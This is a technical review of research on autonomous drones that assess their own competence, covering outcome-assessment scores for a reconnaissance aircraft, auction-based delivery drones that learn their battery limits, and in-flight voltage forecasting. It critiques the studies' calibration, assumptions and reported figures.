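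Three invented forecasts for "at least 3 targets" show how the score behaves.

| Forecast | Chance of at least 3 | U | L | GOA | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 or 4 targets, with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Good |
| 0, 3 or 4 targets, with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Fair |
| 2 or 6 targets, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Very good |

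The first two forecasts have the same chance of success, but their scores differ because the failures in the second are worse. The third has the lowest chance of success and the highest score. GOA is therefore not a probability, and its labels can mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities. The paper describes "fair" as an even chance and "very good" as high certainty of success, but here "fair" goes with a 70% chance and "very good" with a 50% chance.

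Israelsen and colleagues, who developed the framework behind GOA, defend the weighting by distance, arguing that a plain count of successes does not show how far an aircraft is likely to exceed or miss the standard. They acknowledge the drawback that likely small gains combined with unlikely large losses can produce the same score as likely small losses combined with unlikely large gains.

An operator needs the probability of success itself to apply the acceptance threshold L/(B + L) from the first section, where L is the loss from a failure. The software already has the data to estimate this probability from the share of the 25 rollouts that meet the minimum. With only two classes, failure and success, GOA equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success. With more classes, GOA also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. For example, the same rollouts can get one score if battery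 charge is divided into 1% steps and another if it is divided into two halves.

### Calm air and a 7 m/s wind

Conlon and colleagues report the following means and standard deviations.

| Outcome | Calm | 7 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge left | 52% ± 23 points | 27% ± 23 points |
| Time to first target | 17 ± 4 s | 16 ± 8 s |
| Targets visited | 3 ± 0 | 2.5 ± 1 |

Wind roughly halves the remaining charge, because the aircraft needs more thrust and more corrections to stay on course. If an operator asks for at least 40% charge at the end, the label is "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in wind. But the results vary widely, with a spread of 23 points. If they follow a bell curve, the chance of ending with at least 40% is only about 70% in calm air and 29% in wind.

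In calm air the aircraft flew either left or right and visited the three targets on that side. In wind its paths wandered, and it visited anywhere from none to four. For "at least 3 targets", the label falls from "very good" in calm air to "fair" in wind. The average number of targets visited falls only from 3 to 2.5, so most of the change in the label comes from the wider spread, which an operator looking only at averages would miss. For "at least 4 targets", the label is "very bad" in both conditions, although the aircraft occasionally reached a fourth target in wind.

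The figures for the first target are not quite consistent. The paper gives a GOA of +1 for any time limit above 20 seconds, in calm air and in wind. A score of exactly +1 requires every rollout to meet the limit. Yet in wind the aircraft sometimes arrived only in the last few seconds, and sometimes visited no target at all. The time scale runs from 0 to 60 seconds and has no class for flights that never arrive. If the software left out those flights, the forecast of arrival time was too optimistic.

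Even a perfect score from 25 rollouts is compatible with a simulated failure rate of up to 11%, by the bound for records without failures.

### Forecasts without a separate outcome

An operator can rely on these scores only if the forecasts match later flights well. The paper is inconsistent about where the rollouts came from. According to a diagram caption, they are samples from the learned world model. But in the description of the experiment, GOA samples 25 rollouts from Gazebo, and in the description of the method, Gazebo calculates the result of each control input. The rollouts therefore most likely came from Gazebo, while the world model only helped to choose the controls.

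If so, the same program produces both the forecast and the flights it predicts. A second batch of Gazebo flights would match the first, apart from sampling error, even if Gazebo's physics were unrealistic. Errors in the world model would make the aircraft fly badly, but the rollouts would include the bad flying, so the forecast would still be accurate for flights in Gazebo. Forecasts for outdoor flights lack this advantage because no simulator reproduces the aircraft's surroundings exactly.

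If the rollouts came from the world model after all, its errors could cause false confidence. Checking for this would require flying the same missions in Gazebo and comparing the results, which the researchers don't report doing. They describe the same trajectories as predictions in the results section and as observed performance in the discussion.

The study therefore shows that GOA is sensitive to wind, but not that its forecasts are calibrated. Sensitivity matters because a score that ignored a 7 m/s wind would be useless. But if every forecast overstated the remaining charge by 20 points, flights in calm air would still score better than flights in wind, and the experiment would not reveal the error.

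The software also received the correct wind. If an operator relied on a forecast of calm air but the wind was really 7 m/s, the software would give "very good" for both the three-target case and the 40%-charge case. The rollouts for the actual conditions give "fair" and "very bad", respectively.

Members of the same group have also tested forecasts on simpler machines. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) simulated a cart balancing a pole and a robot arm pushing a ball to a target. Their world model generates a range of possible futures from the starting state alone. They made 1,000 forecasts for each task and compared them with the simulated outcomes. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.145 for the cart and 0.088 for the arm. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The forecast probabilities for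 the arm were also close to the observed frequencies.

They also tested a recurrent network that predicts only a single future. When they added random disturbances to the cart, this network scored 0.485, far worse than always stating 50%, while the generative model scored 0.175. The reconnaissance aircraft's world model also appears to predict a single future, so its rollouts could easily understate the effect of gusts.

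*Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2023) comes closer to the test that the reconnaissance study lacks, because one of its two test environments is an uncrewed aircraft. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed train an ensemble of world models, subtract a randomly chosen member's prediction from each observed trajectory, and train a generative model on the differences. The subtraction is meant to avoid counting uncertainty about the model a second time as chance. They report calibrated forecasts over the full task. They measured Brier scores and the distance between forecast and observed trajectories, so their results support forecasting by rollouts more than they support GOA.

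Comparing forecasts with outcomes can also show that the forecasts add little. In *Analysis of Influencing Factors in Planning Military UAV Missions using Machine Learning*, Prokhorov, Fedorovich and colleagues trained several models to predict the success of simulated military missions directly from features such as route length, altitude, weather and threats. The best model was right 68.5% of the time, but about 64% of the test missions failed, so a program that always predicted failure would have been almost as accurate. The paper reports that the models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, but about 35% of the missions that one model rated at least 60% likely to succeed still failed. The paper names its reliance on simulated data as a key limitation and calls for tests against real missions.

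### Five checks on the same decision

GOA is part of a broader framework, factorized machine self-confidence (FaMSeC), which divides an autonomous system's confidence into five factors. For the reconnaissance aircraft, these factors would correspond to the following questions.

| Factor | Question | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Do the forecast results meet the operator's minimum? | Formulas and simulations, including GOA |
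| Solver quality | Does the planner do about as well as a trusted one? | Formulas and simulations |
| Model quality | Do the world model's predictions match recorded flights? | Partial methods, some used on ground robots |
| Alignment | Does the reward function express what the operator wants? | Mostly ideas |
| Past experience | How did similar missions turn out? | Mostly ideas |

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) explains that the studies of outcome and solver quality assumed ideal values for the other three factors. A good outcome score therefore depends on the model being right, the planner being adequate and the software pursuing the operator's actual goal.

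*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) compares solver quality to an athlete's ability. A strong athlete may rightly expect to lose when far behind, and a weak, naive one may misjudge the game. To calculate solver quality, engineers run a trusted planner on many tasks and train a model to predict its rewards on new ones. Before a mission, the software simulates the planner it will use and compares the distribution of its rewards with the one predicted for the trusted planner. The score depends on how much the two distributions overlap, which has the higher mean, and how large the difference is relative to the usual range of rewards.

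Israelsen and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery truck that must evade a motorcycle gang. On a small road network, planners that searched 6 to 10 moves ahead performed about equally well. On a larger network, planners that searched 7 or 10 moves ahead did far worse than a trusted planner that searched 25 moves ahead. A planner's performance on easy missions may therefore not predict its performance on harder ones. In the reconnaissance study, a solver-quality score could help show whether the aircraft can visit at most three targets in calm air or whether its random search missed a plan that visits more.

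Model quality is the score most directly relevant to false confidence. Like the residual checks in the previous section, it compares predictions with flight records, but it measures how probable the recorded changes are under the world model. If the forecast was for calm air but the wind is 7 m/s, the model-quality score would soon drop. The outcome score from before takeoff might still be +1, but the operator would know that it was based on a false assumption.

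This check needs flight records, so it cannot assess a first mission in new surroundings. Israelsen and colleagues also call it an open problem for models that are simulators or deep neural networks, and the reconnaissance aircraft uses both.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can partly fill the gap, because it needs no record of the new situation. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) tried this with the simulated robot arm in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*. They measured the uncertainty due to ignorance in bits, with more bits meaning more disagreement.

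| Situation | Forecast chance of success | Uncertainty due to ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no disturbances | 99.6% | 0.376 bits |
| Familiar, random disturbances | 75.2% | 0.508 bits |
| Out of distribution | 84.3% | 0.690 bits |

The forecasts alone make the unfamiliar situation look safer than the one with disturbances, but the last column shows that the forecast for the unfamiliar situation is the least dependable. A self-assessment that gave only the 84.3% figure would leave out this main reason to doubt it. The paper does not compare the forecasts with actual success rates, so we can't tell whether 84.3% is too high.

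The reconnaissance study also raises a question of alignment. Its reward function weights a target a thousand times as heavily as one second at ground level. A crash also prevents the aircraft from visiting its remaining targets, but after the last reachable target the software has almost no incentive to avoid crashing, and few operators would be so indifferent to losing the aircraft.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the software could report all five factors or only the lowest. Reporting only the lowest would prevent a high outcome score from hiding a poor model. They warn that this protection is limited because much of the data for every factor comes from the system's own picture of the task.

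### The DARPA programme and the missing flight data

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, partly funded the reconnaissance study. The same contract supported both 2022 studies of the robot arm. Israelsen and colleagues link this research to DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML), which aimed to build learning systems that assess their own performance and report it to people.

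DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), which announced the programme, gives the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car has distinguished people from objects with 90% accuracy over more than 1,000 attempts. The other has been 99% accurate, but over fewer than 100 attempts. If the second car was right 98 times out of 99, its true accuracy is probably at least 95%, so it is the better choice despite its shorter record. This assumes that conditions on the earlier nights were similar.

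CAML asked its research teams to measure four properties of a self-assessment:

- Coverage: does it include everything that affects performance?
- Correctness: does it get the effect of each influence right?
- Fidelity: does it predict the level of performance accurately?
- Reliability: does the system maintain the level it has stated?

Unlike the Brier scores for the cart and the robot arm, the GOA scores for the reconnaissance aircraft don't measure fidelity, because the study has no separate outcomes to compare them with.

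The defence company BAE Systems took a different approach under CAML. Its *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust in machine learning* (2020) describes separate software that audits a learning system by comparing its present surroundings with its past experience. The first version could detect surroundings the system had not been trained for. BAE Systems planned for MindfuL to report, for example, that a system had navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80% accuracy, and to recommend that a person take over. This resembles FaMSeC's factor for past experience, combined with novelty detection. A count of earlier attempts is easier to check than a simulated forecast, but it helps little with a mission nobody has flown. The contract was worth about $5 million over three years, and the company planned demonstrations in simulation and on prototype hardware later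 in 2020.

DARPA's *CAML* page lists the programme as complete but gives no flight-test results. Conlon and colleagues leave tests on live aircraft with human operators to future work. Experiments with people and ground robots suggest that such reports can improve operators' decisions, but the researchers caution that it is not obvious how to present them to someone supervising a much faster aircraft.

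Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop with a graphics processor, the 25 rollouts took 46.7 seconds on average, while calculating the scores took less than a thousandth of a second. The wait for the rollouts is acceptable before takeoff, but a new forecast started at the beginning of the one-minute mission would finish with only 13 seconds left. At the same speed, 3,000 rollouts, enough to show a failure rate below 0.1% if none failed, would take about an hour and a half. If computing time grows in proportion to flight time, 25 rollouts of a one-hour mission would take about 47 minutes.

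Reusing parts of earlier rollouts could save time, although a change in the weather or the task may make them invalid. A ground robot can stop and wait for a new assessment, but a fixed-wing aircraft must keep flying, so it needs a safe course to follow while the software recalculates.

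## Delivery drones that learn which orders to accept

The forecasts in the previous section need an accurate simulator of the aircraft. A delivery company may not have one for each of its drones, because two drones of the same model can differ in battery wear and therefore in range. In *Ready, Bid, Go!* (Talamali, Miyauchi et al., 2025), each drone instead learns its limits from its own deliveries. After each attempt, it records whether it reached the customer and adjusts its rule for accepting orders. So far the method has run only in simulation.

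The simulated fleet has 25 drones at one fulfilment centre. Each battery held 800 Wh when new and has a random state of health between 50% and 100%, which stays fixed throughout the run. The drone's software can read the battery's state of charge but not its state of health or the power the drone draws. Orders for parcels of 0.5 to 5 kg arrive at random from customers 1 to 6 km away. The centre announces one order at a time, oldest first, and every waiting drone whose software rates the order as feasible bids on it. If no drone bids, the centre moves on to the next order.

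### A rule with three inputs

The software decides on the basis of the distance d, the parcel mass m and the current charge s. It calculates

f = w₁d + w₂m + w₃s + b

and bids if f is zero or more. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the constant b are different for each drone and change as it learns. Before the calculation, the software rescales the inputs so that kilometres, kilograms and percentages are comparable. Every combination of distance, mass and charge is a point in a three-dimensional space, and the points where f = 0 form a flat plane that separates accepted orders from refused ones. This type of classifier is a linear support vector machine.

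The weights do the work of the missing battery data. For a drone at 60% health, the paper's energy formula and its rule for turning back imply that a good linear rule would be roughly

accept if charge (%) ≥ 17 × distance (km) + 4 × mass (kg) − 11.

For a drone at full health, all three numbers would be 40% smaller. The software has to find such numbers by trial.

The bid is the distance from the point to the plane, f/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Suppose both drones are fully charged and the order is a 2 kg parcel for a customer 3 km away. The worn drone needs 48% charge by its rule and the healthy one needs 29%, so they bid about 1.4 and 2.2. Talamali and colleagues treat a higher bid as higher confidence. But a bid is not a probability, so an operator cannot check its calibration or compare it with an acceptance threshold such as 0.95. Platt scaling, a standard remedy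 mentioned in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), fits a curve that converts distances from the plane into probabilities, but the delivery drones do not use it.

All bidders broadcast their bids and apply the same rule to pick the winner, so the fleet needs no central dispatcher. The study compares three rules: the lowest bid wins, the highest bid wins, or a random bidder wins.

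### Turning back at half charge

The winning drone flies out at 10 m/s. If its charge falls to half its takeoff level before it reaches the customer, it brings the parcel back.

With the heaviest parcel, a drone draws about 1,670 W, so a healthy battery lasts 28.75 minutes. At 60% health, a full battery holds 480 Wh. The drone uses half of that in about eight and a half minutes, after flying 5.2 km, and must then turn back. An order for a customer 6 km away is therefore infeasible for this drone at any charge, while a healthy drone could fly 8.6 km before turning back. The worn battery holds just enough energy for the round trip, because the drone flies home empty and draws less power. Only the turn-back rule makes the order infeasible, but the rule is reasonable because the trip would use 477 of the 480 Wh.

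After each attempt, the software stores the distance, the mass and the takeoff charge, with a label y of +1 for a delivery and −1 for an aborted attempt. It then calculates a loss, which measures how badly the rule fitted the outcome:

loss = max(0, 1 − yf)² if yf ≥ −1, and −4yf otherwise.

Stochastic gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce this loss. A small penalty on large weights keeps the rule from changing too much. The loss depends strongly on how far inside its limits the drone appeared to be.

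| Value of f at takeoff | Loss after a delivery | Loss after an aborted attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 |

An aborted attempt always makes the drone more cautious by tightening the boundary between the orders it accepts and those it refuses. A completed delivery loosens the boundary only if the order was close to it, and the drone then bids for slightly harder orders. Because the drone never finds out how a refused order would have gone, it can correct false refusals only indirectly, through successful deliveries near the boundary.

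Every drone starts with the same two invented records. In one, a fully charged drone delivers the lightest parcel to the nearest customer. In the other, a drone with an empty battery fails to deliver the heaviest parcel to the farthest customer. Because the records are at opposite ends of each range, the first rule gives distance, mass and charge roughly equal weight. This rule makes even a fully charged drone refuse the heaviest parcel for the farthest customer, although a healthy drone could deliver it.

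### Easy orders teach nothing

Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting, because a buyer learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies how many mistakes a learner must make under this feedback when it can choose which case to judge next. For any family of rules as simple as a plane in three dimensions, the learner's excess mistakes, meaning those beyond what the best rule in the family would make, grow in the worst case with about the square root of the number of cases. Four times as many orders would bring about twice as many excess mistakes, so the excess error rate would fall by about half. Unlike this learner, a delivery drone cannot choose its sequence of orders, but customers don't pick orders to mislead it either.

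*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example of the same problem outside robotics: judges find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they grant release. In the drone fleet, what a drone learns depends on both its own rule and who wins the auctions. If the highest bid wins, each order goes to the drone for which it is easiest. The winner usually starts with a large f, delivers the parcel, and learns nothing, as the lower rows of the table show. If the lowest bid wins, the order goes to the drone closest to its limit, where either outcome changes its rule.

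Talamali and colleagues simulated each version 20 times for eight weeks, with an order arriving every 15 minutes on average. At the end of each simulated week, they tested every drone's rule on 1,000 random combinations of distance, mass and charge, checking whether it correctly predicted if the drone could complete the delivery. After eight weeks, the rules were right about 97% of the time in the version where the least confident bidder won, and less than 85% in the version where the most confident bidder won. About half of the test combinations are feasible under the paper's energy formula, so a drone that always bid would be right about 50% of the time.

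This agrees with research on choosing training examples. Margin sampling, a common technique for support vector machines, selects the cases nearest the current boundary for labeling, and an auction won by the lowest bid unintentionally has much the same effect. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025), on classifiers that must keep their error rate below a limit, also finds that cases near the boundary are the ones to test. *Efficient regime boundary detection* cautions that margin sampling improves the boundary only locally. A drone that rarely encounters long trips with light parcels may therefore keep a poor rule for them.

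Choosing the least confident bidder also led to more deliveries and shorter delivery times at every order rate. In *The Least Confident Delivery Drone Gets the Job* (2025), TU Darmstadt, the lead researcher's university, attributes these gains to both better learning and a better match between drones and orders. For example, a worn drone that takes the 3 km order leaves the healthy one free for a 6 km order. The paper does not separate the two effects. The researchers could do so by giving every drone a perfect rule for accepting orders from the start and comparing the ways of choosing a winner again.

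Harder orders tended to go to drones with healthier batteries. When Talamali and colleagues set all drones to full charge and offered them a range of orders, the winners' average battery health ran from 50% for easy orders to about 70% for hard ones. At 60% charge, it ran from 50% to 100%. The software had thus learned something about each battery's health without measuring it.

When orders came every 25 minutes or faster, the least confident rule led to the largest share of aborted attempts of the three rules. Talamali and colleagues suggest this is because drones using it more often fly near their limits. When orders came more slowly, the same rule led to the smallest share. Under the most confident rule, slower orders did not reduce the share, possibly because an auction won by the highest bid favours any drone whose rule overstates its range.

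### Against a fixed charge threshold

Talamali and colleagues also ran the fleet with fixed charge thresholds from 50% to 100%, in 10-point steps, and found that 80% worked best overall. The learning drones had no such tuning beforehand. At one order every 20 minutes, about 4,032 orders arrive in eight weeks.

| | Learned rule, least confident bidder wins | Fixed threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered (median) | about 3,600 | about 2,800 |
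| Share of expected orders | 89% | 69% |
| Median delivery time | 17 minutes | over 6,500 minutes |

The second delivery time is more than four days because the fixed-threshold fleet fell behind and its queue kept growing. With an order every 40 minutes, the two strategies did equally well. The advantage of learning also grew with a smaller fleet and shrank with a larger one, so it seems to come from using scarce drones better.

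Much of that advantage probably depends on how the simulated batteries charge. In the paper's formula, the charging rate is proportional to the missing charge, so a battery at 40% charges three times as fast as one at 80%. Charging from 40% to 80% takes more than nine hours. A drone that can leave at 40% with a light parcel avoids this wait and does more of its charging at low battery levels, where charging is faster. If real chargers slow down only when the battery is nearly full, a fixed threshold would be less of a disadvantage.

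The learning drones aborted more attempts than the threshold drones when orders came every 25 minutes or faster. This alone does not show that they were overconfident, because if an aborted attempt wastes only time and energy, a company may do better by attempting doubtful orders than by leaving them in the queue. However, TU Darmstadt's statement that the approach could lead to more reliable delivery systems calls for caution. In the simulations, the learning fleet made more deliveries, but it also had more failed attempts in busy periods.

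Drones that have learned their limits can also reserve an order before they have enough charge to deliver it. Each drone uses its rule and its expected charging rate to calculate when it will be ready, and bids that waiting time. By the linear rule above, the worn drone needs 69% charge to carry 3 kg over 4 km, so if it is at 50%, it bids about four hours. If no drone can leave at once, the order goes to the one with the shortest wait. With such reservations, the queue after eight weeks held fewer old orders but a larger number of recent ones, and the backlog grew overall. A drone whose rule overstates its range will also hold a reserved order for hours before failing to deliver it.

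### What protects the drone while it learns

A drone can learn from failed attempts only if it survives them. In this study, its survival depends on the fixed turn-back rule, which works like a simple run-time monitor. Even if the learned rule is badly wrong in the first weeks, the drone will still come home. When it turns back, the order returns to its old place in the queue, where another drone can take it.

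Turning back at half charge leaves no reserve, however. A drone that aborts still carries its parcel, so the return takes as much energy as the outward leg and the drone lands with an empty battery. Talamali and colleagues risked losing drones when they let them continue below half charge. Turning back earlier is safer but shortens the range. If the worn drone turns back at 60% of its takeoff charge, an aborted flight ends with 20% charge, but the drone can carry the heaviest parcel only 4.1 km instead of 5.2 km. With turn-back points of 55% to 70%, both strategies delivered fewer parcels, but the learning fleet still beat the fixed threshold.

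The simulation also has no wind, and even a light wind can make the half-charge rule fail. Suppose the worn drone takes the 5 kg parcel to the customer 6 km away with a 3 m/s tailwind. If its speed of 10 m/s is airspeed, it covers the ground at 13 m/s and arrives with 55% of its charge, so the rule does not turn it back. It delivers the parcel and flies home against the wind at 7 m/s. The return leg needs 284 Wh, but the battery has only 266 Wh left, so the drone comes down about 400 m short of the centre. It would never add the flight to its records, so its own data would lack the worst kind of error.

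A return check that uses the current wind would catch this case. Li and colleagues use such a check, with an extra allowance for a longer route home. Their planner also accounts for wind when evaluating each leg. When they removed wind from that evaluation, the success rate fell from 92.4% to 82.7% and the failure rate rose from 3.5% to 7.5%. Talamali and colleagues plan to add wind speed and direction to the inputs of their learned rule. This would help the drone decide which orders to accept, but the turn-back rule would need the same information.

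The decision rule f ≥ 0 accepts orders on the boundary, where success is roughly as likely as failure, so it suits only missions in which failure does little harm. An operator who wants more caution could require a larger f before a drone bids. But if the operator requires an f of at least 1, every completed delivery has a loss of zero, so only aborted attempts would correct the rule, and they only make it more cautious. The drone would be safer, but it could no longer learn that it was refusing feasible orders.

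### Where a flat boundary goes wrong

The 97% figure does not separate false acceptances from false refusals, so between 0% and 5.7% of the accepted test orders could be infeasible. The test also weights all combinations equally. In practice, an auction won by the lowest bid keeps selecting orders near the boundary, where errors are most common.

Talamali and colleagues also do not say whether they include the turn-back rule when they compare each decision with the drone's true capacity and energy use. The worn drone's 6 km order, for example, is feasible by energy alone but not under the rule. The two standards disagree on about 4% of the test combinations, so a drone that had learned the turn-back limit perfectly would score about 96% if the test ignored the rule. The reported 97% suggests that the test includes it.

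Some of the remaining errors occur because a linear rule can't match the shape of the boundary. An extra kilogram takes more energy to carry the farther the drone flies. For the worn drone, raising the parcel mass from 0.5 to 5 kg adds 5 percentage points to the charge needed for a 1 km delivery and 30 points for a 6 km delivery. A linear rule has to add the same amount at every distance, and the rule given earlier adds 18 points, with the following results.

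| Order | Charge really needed | Charge demanded by the linear rule | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg, 1 km | 14% | 8% | False acceptance at 10% charge |
| 5 kg, 5 km | 97% | 94% | False acceptance at 95% charge |
| 0.5 kg, 6 km | 86% | 93% | False refusal at 90% charge |

The first error may appear in the study's results. Winning drones at 10% charge had an average health above 70%, which Talamali and colleagues take as a sign that only capable drones fly at such low charge. But by their energy formula, a drone at that charge needs a health of about 86% to deliver even the lightest parcel to the nearest customer, so some of the winning bids were probably false acceptances. A curved boundary could fix this, but the drones would have to learn more numbers from the same few flights.

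### Calculating the limit or sharing records

Other work on drone delivery calculates energy needs instead of learning from failures. In *TriDeliver* (2026), a drone keeps about 10% of its full battery in reserve, checks its planned route against an energy model, and sends an offer only if the route is feasible. *Reducing QUBO Complexity in Drone Delivery Through Classical Feasibility Preprocessing* (Illésová, Novák and Beseda, 2026) estimates the energy for each leg as distance × (e₀ + e₁ × payload), where e₀ and e₁ are fixed constants, and removes every mission that exceeds the drone's energy capacity or payload limit. These two checks cut the number of yes-or-no variables in the planning problem by about 30%.

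These calculations work from the first day, without any failed attempts, but they need an accurate figure for battery capacity. If the software still used 800 Wh for the worn drone, it would predict that the drone would return from the 6 km delivery with 323 Wh left, when it would actually have 3 Wh. Talamali and colleagues compare their method only with fixed thresholds, which ignore both distance and mass. A calculation that used a regularly measured capacity would be a harder test, and it might well outperform their method.

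The learning drones also record only whether they delivered the parcel, not how much charge they used. On the 3 km delivery with a 2 kg parcel, the healthy drone's charge falls by 27 percentage points and the worn drone's by 45, so one such flight would be almost enough to reveal the difference in capacity. Software that also learned from the charge used on each flight would probably need far fewer failures to learn which orders to accept.

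Sharing records could also help. *Acting on the Unseen* (2026) studies teams of robots that face far more tasks than they can try. A robot that learns each task only from its own attempts can do no better than an average guess on a task it has never attempted. But if a few common factors determine which robots can do which tasks, it can estimate its chances from the successes it observes among its teammates. The delivery fleet fits this description unusually well. Its drones differ only in battery health, so the charge needed for each order follows the same pattern across the fleet, multiplied by a factor specific to each drone's battery. The drones could learn the pattern together, and each would have to learn only its own factor.

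Faster learning matters more once batteries age. At one order every 20 minutes, 3,600 deliveries come to 144 per drone, or about 18 a week. Talamali and colleagues expect their rule to capture propeller wear and similar faults too, which is plausible because anything that shortens a drone's range will eventually cause aborted attempts. But they kept every battery's health constant for all eight weeks. A drone whose battery suddenly lost a fifth of its capacity would keep bidding by its old rule. Unless something measured the loss in flight, the drone would have to abort several deliveries before the rule adjusted.

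## Drones that recheck battery and damage in flight

The delivery drones in the previous section discover a weak battery only through aborted deliveries. An aircraft can find out sooner if its software measures its condition in flight and keeps forecasting whether it can finish the mission. *Safe to Fly?* (Taye, Coursey and colleagues, 2025) presents such a forecast for a simulated eight-rotor, 10 kg delivery drone. Every 5 seconds after takeoff, the software predicts the battery's voltage for the rest of the route. The drone flies on if the predicted voltage stays at or above 18 V, and otherwise diverts to the nearest warehouse or emergency landing site.

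The forecast is about voltage because a battery can fail to power the motors while it still holds plenty of energy. Its voltage sags under a heavy load, and sags further as the charge runs down. *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* (Kidambi, 2026) simulates a small drone that crosses three patches of strong wind in 150 seconds and uses about 13 Wh, a little under a fifth of its battery. The drone completes the flight if it starts with 92% charge. If it starts with 55%, even the best plan lets the voltage fall to 12.1 V, below the 12.8 V limit, and requires rotor speeds 7% higher than the battery can support. A check based only on energy would approve this flight, because it would predict a landing with the battery more than a third full.

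### From the route to the voltage

Taye and colleagues' software makes each forecast in five steps:

1. Divide the remaining route into climb, cruise and descent, and calculate how long each will take.
2. Calculate the power that each phase needs.
3. Convert power into current.
4. Predict how the voltage will change under that current.
5. Check whether the lowest predicted voltage is at least 18 V.

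The power formulas come from momentum theory, which treats the rotors as a disc that holds the aircraft up by pushing air down. For hovering,

P = W^(3/2) / (η × √(2ρA)),

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air, A the total area swept by the rotors and η the efficiency of the propulsion system. The cruise formula adds a term for forward motion. With the paper's parameters, it gives almost the same power at 3 m/s as at 5 m/s, because most of the power goes into staying airborne. A slower drone spends longer in the air, however, and therefore needs about 70% more energy per kilometre.

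To find the current I, the software treats the battery as an ideal voltage source V₀ in series with a resistance R. The voltage that reaches the motors is V = V₀ − IR, and the power is P = VI. Combining the two gives

RI² − V₀I + P = 0

I = (V₀ ± √(V₀² − 4RP)) / (2R).

At half charge, V₀ is about 23.1 V. For a cruise power of 1,500 W and a resistance of 0.005 Ω, the two solutions are 66 A at 22.8 V and about 4,550 A at 0.33 V. Both deliver 1,500 W, but the second is close to a short circuit and would turn nearly all the battery's energy into heat inside the battery. Kidambi explicitly uses the smaller current, which is the correct solution.

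The algorithm printed in *Safe to Fly?* reverses the sign of this solution. It gives a current of −66 A, so the next line, which subtracts the charge used, would increase the battery's calculated charge during flight. The paper's charts show positive currents, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version. Some of the listed parameters also disagree with the charts. The listed resistance of 0.05 Ω would give 78 A at half charge, but the charts show 62 to 66 A, which fits 0.005 Ω. The listed weight, rotor area and efficiency give a cruise power of about 640 W instead of 1,500 W.

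If 4RP is greater than V₀², the equation has no solution and the battery cannot deliver the power, so Kidambi's planner treats the route as infeasible. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Lithium-Ion Battery Power Capability for eVTOL Aircraft*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use machine learning to predict a related limit for electric aircraft that take off vertically, the maximum power that the battery can sustain. They also allow for a possible emergency landing.

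At 66 A, the delivery drone's 22 Ah battery loses about 5% of its charge per minute. As the charge falls, so does V₀, and the drone must draw a higher current for the same power. The forecast has to follow this process to the end of the route. Taye and colleagues use a neural differential equation, a neural network whose output is a rate of change. Given the starting voltage, the current and the time, the network outputs how fast the voltage is changing, and a solver adds up the changes in small steps. In the simplest version, each step is

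V(t + Δt) = V(t) + Δt × (rate of change from the network).

The paper's solver uses a more accurate version that averages several rates within each step. A detailed simulation of the battery's chemistry produced 1,000 pairs of current and voltage curves. Taye and colleagues trained the network on 70% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

### A slowdown over Dallas

The test is a simulated delivery in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, to a customer about 1.8 km from the warehouse. Halfway there, 288 seconds into the flight, the electronics that drive the motors overheat, and the drone has to slow from 5 to 3 m/s. The remaining 900 m will take about five minutes instead of three. The software predicts that the voltage will fall below 18 V about 680 seconds into the flight, so the drone cannot safely reach the customer. The coordinates in the paper give the following straight-line distances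 from the point where the drone slows down.

| Destination | Distance | Predicted voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 910 m | Falls below 18 V |
| Emergency site 1 | 790 m | Falls below 18 V |
| Emergency site 2 | 250 m | Stays above 18 V |
| Emergency site 3 | 1,080 m | Falls below 18 V |

The drone diverts to site 2, and the detailed battery simulation confirms that it can get there. The choice is easy because the next-nearest site is three times as far away. The software picks the nearest site before checking whether the drone can reach it. The paper does not specify what the drone should do if that check fails too.

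Taye and colleagues ran 30 simulations of each route and compared the predictions with a detailed aircraft model. The mean error was 35 to 75 W for power, at most about 5% of cruise power, and 0.4 to 0.9 A for current. For the complete flight from the warehouse, the root-mean-square error in power was 295 W, over four times the mean error of 69 W. Root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large errors, so a few short stretches of the flight must have had very large ones, probably around takeoff.

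Each check took at most 3.76 seconds, which fits into the 5-second cycle. The detailed battery model took about 36 times as long, or over two minutes on the longest route. At its normal speed, the drone would fly almost 700 m in that time. But these times come from a powerful computer with 125 GB of memory, and the paper assumes that the software runs on the ground, so a drone would depend on its radio link for every check.

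### One flight, two wrong decisions

Taye and colleagues also built an alternative battery model, a physics-informed neural network. Training penalises such a network for missing the recorded voltages and for breaking known physical laws, here the equations of a simple battery circuit. On the same delivery, before the slowdown, this model wrongly predicted that the voltage would fall too low and would have made the drone abandon a feasible flight. After the slowdown, it failed to predict the real shortfall and would have sent the drone on to the customer.

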